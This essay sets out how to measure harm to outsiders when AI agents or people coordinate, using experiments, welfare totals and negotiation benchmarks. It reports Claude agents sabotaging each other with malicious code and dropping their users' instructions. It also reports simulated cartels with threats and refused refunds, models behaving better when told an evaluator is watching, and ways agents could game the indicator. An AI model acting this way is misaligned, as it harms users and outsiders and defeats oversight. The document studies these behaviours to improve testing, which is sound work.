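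Rivals have also cooperated to pollute more. Gomez Martinez and colleagues mention truck makers who agreed to delay lower-emission engines, and German carmakers who agreed to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Truck buyers and people who breathed the exhaust were outsiders to these agreements.

Gomez Martinez and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Amsterdam to find out what rivals do when they are allowed to coordinate. In the main version, 136 students took part in markets with two firms, one consumer and one third party. Each firm offered either a "fair" or an "unfair" good, and the consumer valued both at 80. The fair good cost its seller 15. The unfair good cost its seller nothing, but the third party lost 70 if the consumer bought it. The group as a whole therefore gained 65 from a sale of the fair good and only 10 from a sale of the unfair one.

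In half of the sessions' markets, firms chose their goods separately. In the others, one firm could first propose which good each would sell, and the other could accept or make a counterproposal. The firms always set prices independently. Students played 24 rounds, in a new group each round.

| | Without coordination | With coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms offer the fair good | 43.5% | 54.6% |
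| Both offer the unfair good | 13.0% | 22.2% |
| One of each | 43.5% | 23.2% |
| Consumer buys the fair good | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| Consumer buys the unfair good | 25.8% | 28.0% |

Coordination led more pairs to offer the same good, but it did not help the third party. The third party's average loss was 18.0 per market without coordination and 19.6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A cooperation score that counted pairs with matching choices would have risen from 57% to 77%, because it would count an agreement to sell only unfair goods the same as an agreement to sell only fair ones.

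The finding that coordination made no overall difference is more secure than the finding that more pairs offered only unfair goods. The significance tests (p = 0.032 for the unfair pairs) treat the students as independent, although they repeatedly met others from the same group of eight. Gomez Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for this would make the tests more conservative. That would strengthen the finding of no overall difference but could weaken the one about unfair pairs.

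Pairs of students who always put their own money first did behave as the theory predicted. Before the market rounds, each student made ten choices between more money for themselves and a larger benefit for someone else, and these students took the money every time, even when giving up 5 would have brought the other person 80. When two of them could coordinate, they often agreed that one would sell the fair good and the other the unfair one, and consumers bought over 40% more fair goods. Selling different goods is also a way to avoid a price war, and average prices in these pairs rose from 22 to 30 for the fair good and from 14 to 31 for the unfair one. There were too few pairs to establish the price rise statistically, but if it is real, consumers paid for part of the third party's gain.

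The students' attitudes mattered more than whether they were allowed to coordinate. Those who cared more about the third party offered the fair good more often and, as consumers, were more likely to avoid the harm. This suggests that a test of AI agents should measure what they do with an opportunity to coordinate, and should not credit or blame them for coordinating.

### The cost of too little coordination

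If testers penalise every form of coordination, agents may learn to avoid agreements that would prevent a fight. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that shows what such a fight can look like. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same server, at first unaware of each other, and each had to rewrite a piece of server software in a different programming language. Each model was tested in 120 runs of up to four hours.

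Each agent quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all agreed to a resolution (truce), or the conflict did not end.

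With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. The final outcomes make the Mythos models look gentler than they were, because these models often locked the others out before making peace.

A truce is a cooperative agreement, and the users who gave the instructions are outsiders to it. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest to see which language performed best. One agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. At most one of the three users could have got what they asked for, but the others could fairly expect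 to hear about the conflict and have a say in it. Both kinds of truce would get the same score for cooperation, although only the truces that asked for a human to decide meet that expectation.

This experiment shows that conflict can start when agents have incompatible tasks and don't know about each other. It doesn't show that penalties for coordination cause conflict, because nobody penalised the agents for coordinating. Another of Anthropic's experiments is more relevant. Agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and had no other means to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. Sellers could use such a forum to agree on a price floor, as Anthropic's pricing agents did over a private channel.

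In the example of the two road repair firms, the total for the firms and the town was 6 with shared cranes, −2 with divided districts and 2 with neither. A ban on all cooperation therefore lowers the total by 4 when the firms would have shared cranes and raises it by 4 when they would have divided the districts, so it does more good than harm only if dividing the districts is more common. The town alone loses 2 from the ban in the first case and gains 6 in the second, so it would favour a ban unless crane-sharing made up more than three quarters of the cases. People who would benefit from useful cooperation may therefore disagree with those who would suffer from collusion about how strict a test should be.

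In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argues that developers have to balance the risks of miscoordination, conflict and collusion against one another. He expects different forms of training to cause different problems. Agents that learn to work for a coordinating agent may defer too readily to a group, which makes large-scale collusion easier. Agents rewarded for their share of the group's success may exaggerate their own contributions or hide their work. Training in competition may teach agents to exploit others, and the pressure to resist exploitation could make them hold on to their current goals and become harder to correct.

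His argument is plausible, but much of it is a forecast about training methods that developers have not yet described in public. One of his own examples also complicates the idea of a trade-off between collusion and conflict. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending-machine market, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, so the same training had apparently produced both the collusion and the conflict. Developers may face a trade-off in some cases, but they shouldn't assume that less collusion always means more fighting.

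### Outsiders who are hard to find

When a loss is spread over many outsiders, each may lose too little to notice. In the sellers' cartel, 100 buyers lose 2 each and 20 lose 1 each, for a total of 220. A tester who ignored individual losses below 3 as trivial would find no victims. Testers should therefore add up the losses before deciding whether they are trivial.

Gomez Martinez and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 96 participants, in which the harm was more diffuse. Buying the unfair good caused a carbon emission instead of taking money from someone in the room. The results resembled those of the first experiment, with some exceptions. This is mildly encouraging for testers who can't put a real victim in front of the agents, but people may respond differently when the harm is larger or they have more to gain.

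Some outsiders are missing from the data because the harm keeps them away. A tester who surveyed the cartel's customers would miss the twenty buyers who no longer buy at a price of 9, and would put the loss at 200 instead of 220. The tester would also miss a firm that never entered a market because the existing sellers had divided it up. To find these outsiders, a tester has to ask who would have bought or entered if the insiders had acted independently.

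Some of the outsiders affected have not arrived yet. Someone who moves next to the factory in ten years will breathe cleaner air if the sellers fit filters now. A test that ends before then would count the buyers' 120 as a loss but miss part of the gain that justifies it. A test can also miss harm if it stops while pricing agents are still learning, because it leaves out the buyers who arrive after prices have gone up. Testers can extend the run or estimate later effects, but either way they have to choose how far ahead to look, and a short horizon favours whichever side gains early.

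Finally, the agents may not know that they are harming an outsider, as in FavorBench. Their ignorance bears on whether they were careless or callous, but the outsider's loss is the same. A tester who wants to judge the agents' motives should tell them about the outsider, but one who wants to estimate the damage in deployment should give them only the information they would have there.

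## Building an indicator that counts outsiders

A tester can supplement an existing cooperation score with two numbers that measure how much insiders gain from the cooperation and how much outsiders lose. Both numbers come from standard welfare accounting, in which economists add up people's gains and losses relative to some alternative. Combining them with a cooperation score is not an established benchmark and has no track record yet.

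### Four steps

1. List everyone affected by what the insiders do, including people who make no move in the game.
2. Choose a baseline. This is usually what would have happened if the insiders had acted independently, adjusted for whatever the setting allows them to agree on.
3. Calculate the insider gain G and the outsider loss L:

   G = insiders' total payoff − insiders' baseline total

   L = outsiders' baseline total − outsiders' total payoff

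4. Report G and L beside the raw score, and state the baseline and the list of outsiders.

If the outsiders gain overall, L is negative. The difference G − L is the change in the total for everyone on the list. It should not replace G and L, as the cartel with the shared warehouse showed.

Outsiders with opposing interests need separate figures. In the agreement to fit filters, the buyers lost 120 and the neighbours gained 120, so a single L for both groups would be 0.

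The payoff definition by Foxabbott and colleagues is stricter than these totals because it requires every colluder to gain. If one seller in a cartel gained 180 and the other lost 40, the cartel would not meet the definition, but G would still be 140 and the buyers would have lost 220.

### Three cases

The table applies the steps to the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, the student experiment by Johnsen and Kvaløy, and the orchard game Cleanup. The baselines are, respectively, the competitive price, mutual defection, and the average scores before the private channel opened.

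| Case | Raw score | G | L | L as a share of the outsiders' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers charge the monopoly price | Δ = 1 | 0.229 | 0.388 | 54% |
| Two students cooperate at StOr's expense | 100% cooperative moves | 30 | 50 | 100% |
| Two agents collude in Cleanup | 3.9% of actions spent cleaning | −1.84 | 10.44 | 94% |

The losses of 0.388 and 50 are not directly comparable because their units differ. Dividing L by G removes the units. The buyers lose 1.69 for each unit the sellers gain, and StOr loses 1.67 for each point the students gain, so by this measure the two kinds of collusion do about equal harm to outsiders relative to what the colluders gain.

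The ratio is unreliable in Cleanup, where the colluders gained nothing. It is −5.7 with the baseline in the table. If the tester instead takes the colluders' baseline from the runs without a tool, G is −0.18 and the ratio is −58. The victims' loss, L, is the same in both cases, but G is so close to zero that a small change in it multiplies the ratio by ten. The tester therefore has to report L on its own. Expressing L as a share of the outsiders' baseline also removes the units, as long as a payoff of zero has a clear meaning.

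Some recent benchmarks already record what happens to outsiders. FavorBench runs the absent team's tests, Lee's market experiments report the buyers' surplus, and *Colosseum* compares the regret of coalition members with that of their colleagues. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* reports separate scores for the colluders and the other players.

### The price of collusion

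Game theorists have studied a related measure, mainly in traffic networks. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines the price of collusion as the total cost to all players in the worst equilibrium with coalitions, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them. A value above 1 means that coalitions can leave players worse off overall.

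Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, proved that the price of collusion is at most 1 if all traffic travels between the same two points, the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side, and delays grow with traffic in a regular way. If drivers have different starting points and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even when delays rise linearly with traffic.

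A coalition can even help the people it leaves out. For example, 100 cars might each choose between a short road and a long one. The short road takes half a minute for every car on it, and the long road always takes 50 minutes. Without a coalition, everyone ends up on the short road, which then also takes 50 minutes. If a company controls 40 of the cars and minimises their combined travel time, it sends 20 of them down the long road. The short road then takes 40 minutes, so the 60 cars outside the coalition each save 10 minutes.

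The company's cars now average 45 minutes, and the 60 other drivers need 40. The company gains 200 minutes in total, so G = 200, and the other drivers gain 600, so L = −600. Total travel time falls from 5,000 minutes to 4,200, so the price of collusion is 0.84. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved more generally that on networks of parallel roads like this one, coalitions lower everyone's travel cost, and drivers outside them do better than the members.

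L/G is −3 here and is also negative in Cleanup, even though outsiders benefited here and lost nearly everything in Cleanup. This is another reason not to rely on the ratio.

The price of collusion has the same weakness as any sum over everybody, because gains to the colluders can offset losses to outsiders. For a market, the closest equivalent is total surplus under competition divided by total surplus under the cartel. For the two sellers who charge 9, this is 680/600, or about 1.13. With the shared warehouse it is 680/700, or about 0.97, so the cartel seems beneficial even though the buyers still lose 220.

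### One large loss and many small ones

L is a sum, so it is the same whether one person loses 200 or a hundred people lose 2 each. Other ways of combining losses distinguish these cases, but they can rank them differently by severity. In this invented example, one of 100 outsiders starts with a payoff of 50, and the others start with 300 each.

| | Total loss | Average loss | Largest loss | Fall in the lowest payoff |
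|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the richer people loses 200 | 200 | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Everyone loses 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns are both meant to protect the worst-off. The largest loss identifies the person the collusion hurt most, while the lowest payoff identifies the poorest person, who may have no connection to the collusion.

The average also depends on how long the list is. If the tester adds 900 people who lose nothing, the average loss falls from 2 to 0.2. It is safer to report the total, the number of people who lose and the largest single loss. For the sellers' cartel, these are 220, 120 and 2.

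A test in *Colosseum* suggests that a team's total reward can fail to reflect harm to a single member. While a team scheduled meetings, several agents repeated the same false claim about one colleague, for example that it was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more widely the others believed it, but the team's total reward was less sensitive to their number. When each of these agents chose a different victim, the false claims spread less and the total reward fell more. The test measured belief in the claims, but the victim's own payoff would be better evidence of its loss.

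### A negotiation benchmark under three welfare measures

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a benchmark in which six language-model agents negotiate over a construction project. The agents represent parties such as a labour union and an environmental league. Each party has a private score of up to 100 for every possible deal, and a minimum score it should accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including two that hold a veto, so one party can end up below its minimum in a successful deal.

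To check that the models weren't ganging up on one party, the researchers added three measures of each deal: the sum of the six scores, the lowest score and the product of the scores. The lowest score and the product followed much the same pattern as the sum, which they took as confirmation that no single agent was dominating.

Two models can have similar success rates but differ widely in how often their deals leave a party below its minimum. Agents based on Qwen2.5-72B reached a successful deal in 17 of 20 games (85%), and every one of those deals left a party below its minimum. Agents based on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters succeeded in 18 games (90%), and only 5 of those deals left a party below its minimum.

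The lowest score can fail to identify an excluded party because it doesn't account for each party's minimum. If a party with a minimum of 60 gets 50, and another with a minimum of 30 gets 35, the lowest score belongs to the party that met its minimum. Measuring L from each party's minimum would record the other party's shortfall of 10. To calculate L this way, the tester has to treat the excluded party as an outsider even though it took part in the talks.

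A deal can exclude a party without any collusion. Of the 720 possible deals in this game, 55 are successful, and 43 of those leave one party short. Agents that chose at random among the successful deals would leave a party short 78% of the time. In another of the benchmark's games, most successful deals satisfy everyone. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 16 of 20 runs of that game and left nobody short, so its record in the first game reflects the available deals as well as the model's behaviour.

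Deliberate harm can also leave the success rate unchanged. Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 85% when all parties were willing to compromise, when one party tried to sabotage the talks, and when the saboteur targeted the labour union. Yet Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that targeting the union lowered the union's score.

### Raising the harm

G and L describe outcomes. A tester who wants to know whether agents would give up a gain for the outsiders' sake has to vary the harm to outsiders and see how the agents respond.

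The experiments with people mostly compared a harmless game with one harmful version. A tester can learn more by keeping the insiders' payoffs fixed and increasing the harm in steps. In the Stavanger game, each defection could send StOr h points instead of 25. For mutual cooperation, G would then stay at 30 and L would be 2h.

The steps also give a rough estimate of how much the players care. If both value one of StOr's points at w of their own, the required chance of another round becomes

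(10 + hw) / (25 − hw).

With the experiment's chance of 3/4, cooperation should break down once hw exceeds 5. That limit is h = 5 for players who value StOr's points as much as their own, and h = 100 for players who value them at a twentieth of their own. At h = 100, the players gain 30 points from mutual cooperation and StOr loses 200.

If agents cooperate as much at h = 100 as at h = 0, their high cooperation score is a false positive. The two studies of large harms that Johnsen and Kvaløy describe suggest that people would not behave this way. The estimate of w is rough because it assumes that both partners care equally about StOr and feel no particular loyalty to each other.

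Cooperation may also stay constant because a model's choices don't depend on the numbers it is given. The tester can check this by lowering the chance of another round to 1/4, which is too low to keep selfish players cooperating. An agent that responds to its payoffs should then defect more.

The apparent baseline can mislead in the other direction. StOr could start each round with 2h points and lose h for every cooperative move. This would leave its final payoffs unchanged but make cooperating look like taking money instead of withholding a gift. If cooperation falls much further in this version, the agents are responding partly to how the game is described. Each step should use a fresh conversation, because a model that is shown the harm rising from one game to the next may infer the purpose of the test.

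### Telling agents about the harm

A second test keeps the harm constant and changes only whether the agents are told what the outsider stands to lose. The cooperation rates in this table are invented.

| Cooperation when not told | Cooperation when told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | The agents did not know about the harm |
| 90% | 90% | The agents knew and were indifferent |
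| 30% | 30% | The agents rarely cooperate anyway |

A score of 90% without the information is a false positive whether the agents don't know they are harming outsiders or don't care. Information protects outsiders when the agents don't know, as the feedback in FavorBench did, but indifferent agents need a different incentive, different training or a restriction on what they can do.

The information should give the amount of harm without commenting on whether it is wrong. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* shows how much such a comment can affect agents' choices. When the researchers added ethical concerns to the standard offer, the larger models accepted at most 16% of offers, while three of the smaller models still accepted more than half. The standard offer had already disclosed the unfairness, so the added text may have prompted concern for the other players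 or just signalled which answer the researchers wanted.

An agent may also disregard an outsider because most tests tell it to maximise its own score and it takes that instruction literally. When the researchers removed the instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted the private channel every time. A tester should therefore run the informed version with and without the instruction. Asking agents afterwards what the outsider received also helps, because an agent that misread the payoffs can look indifferent.

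### Items where refusing is correct

Tests of cooperation usually reward accepting a partner's proposal. A test that also includes proposals an agent should refuse can detect agents that accept everything.

The cooperativeness scale by Romero and colleagues is built this way. Half of its items have an upper limit, above which an agent is too cooperative to choose correctly. If the model behind the scale holds, agents at the top and bottom levels get only half the items right, and an agent at level 0 gets them all right. The scale can catch a cartel, though, only if the person writing an item marks it as one to refuse because outsiders would lose.

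Each item to refuse should have a harmless counterpart, like the road repair firms' proposals to lend cranes and to divide the districts. The tester can then calculate

discrimination = share of harmless offers accepted − share of harmful offers accepted.

An agent that accepts only the harmless offers scores 100 percentage points. One that treats both kinds alike scores 0, however cooperative it is.

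For example, the researchers who offered secret tools also offered tools that every player could use. Qwen2.5-72B accepted all the fair tools and none of the unfair ones, so its discrimination score is 100. GPT-4.1 accepted everything and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused everything, so both score 0. A test with only unfair offers would rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 equal to Qwen2.5-72B, and a test with only fair offers would rank GPT-4.1 equal to Qwen2.5-72B. A high score for accepting fair offers is a false positive if discrimination is near 0, as it is for GPT-4.1.

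Even a perfect result can depend on the wording. When the researchers described all the tools neutrally, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the secret tools more often than ordinary analysis and guidance tools, which it accepted at most 37% of the time, so its discrimination became negative. The researchers conclude that the model was not just accepting every offer. But it had evidently not learned to avoid secret advantages, and a tester who used only the first wording would have missed this.

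### How the indicator can fail

The wrong baseline can change the size of L or even its sign. In Liar's Bar, L for the two players outside the alliance is −0.14 if the baseline is their average before the private channel opened, and 1.66 if it is their average in the runs without a tool. The channel therefore helped them slightly under the first baseline and harmed them under the second.

In the harmful version of the Stavanger game, StOr lost 24 points per pair in each round compared with mutual defection. It lost only 5.5 compared with what it would have received if the students playing it had cooperated as often as those in the harmless version. The first figure is the loss from all their cooperation, and the second is the loss from their cooperating more than the students in the harmless version did. When two baselines are defensible, a tester should report L for both.

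A baseline from real markets needs particular care. If two sellers have already settled at 1.77 and the tester uses last year's prices as the baseline, L is 0 even though buyers are paying well above the competitive price.

Leaving out an outsider usually makes the indicator look better than it should. In the traveler's dilemma, G is 6 when both players name 5 instead of 2, and L is 0 if the tester forgets the airline. To catch such omissions, the tester can check each case where G exceeds L and should be able to name the saving or new value that accounts for the difference. In this example the players created nothing worth 6, so somebody must have paid it. The check can't find outsiders who lose without anyone gaining, as in Cleanup.

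Misjudging who belongs to the coalition also distorts L. *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor knows the members, which may not be true outside a test. Suppose a cartel has three sellers, and the tester mistakes one of them for an independent seller. If that seller gains 60 and the buyers lose 220, the tester will report an L of 160. Reporting separate figures for the seller and the buyers would show the buyers' full loss.

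A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. The researchers who offered the secret tools added a sentence about an outside evaluator to some prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the neutrally described channel every time without this sentence and refused it every time with it, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints in 68% of offers both when the prompt mentioned no evaluator and when it mentioned one that could not see the decision. The rate fell to 36% when the evaluator could see it. A low L is therefore weak evidence if the models could recognise the test. *Colosseum* uses realistic workplace tasks, which may make recognition less likely, but it did not measure how often the models noticed. Varying the mention of an evaluator gives some idea of how fragile a result is.

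Training agents on the indicator would create a further problem, because agents can improve the number without reducing the harm. An agent rewarded for a low L might leave the listed buyers alone and squeeze an unlisted supplier. It might delay a price rise until after the test ends, or charge high prices while the tester collects the baseline. If the reward is for a low L/G, it can also raise G without changing the outsiders' loss. An agent trained only on refusal items could learn to refuse everything, including useful agreements.

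Developers can keep some outsiders, baselines and refusal items out of training and save them for testing. If L falls when measured on the outsiders in the training data but not on the others, the agents have learned the specifics of the training cases. Developers can also change the game so that agents gain less from colluding, as in the three interventions that Foxabbott and colleagues tested, and use the indicator only to check whether the change worked.
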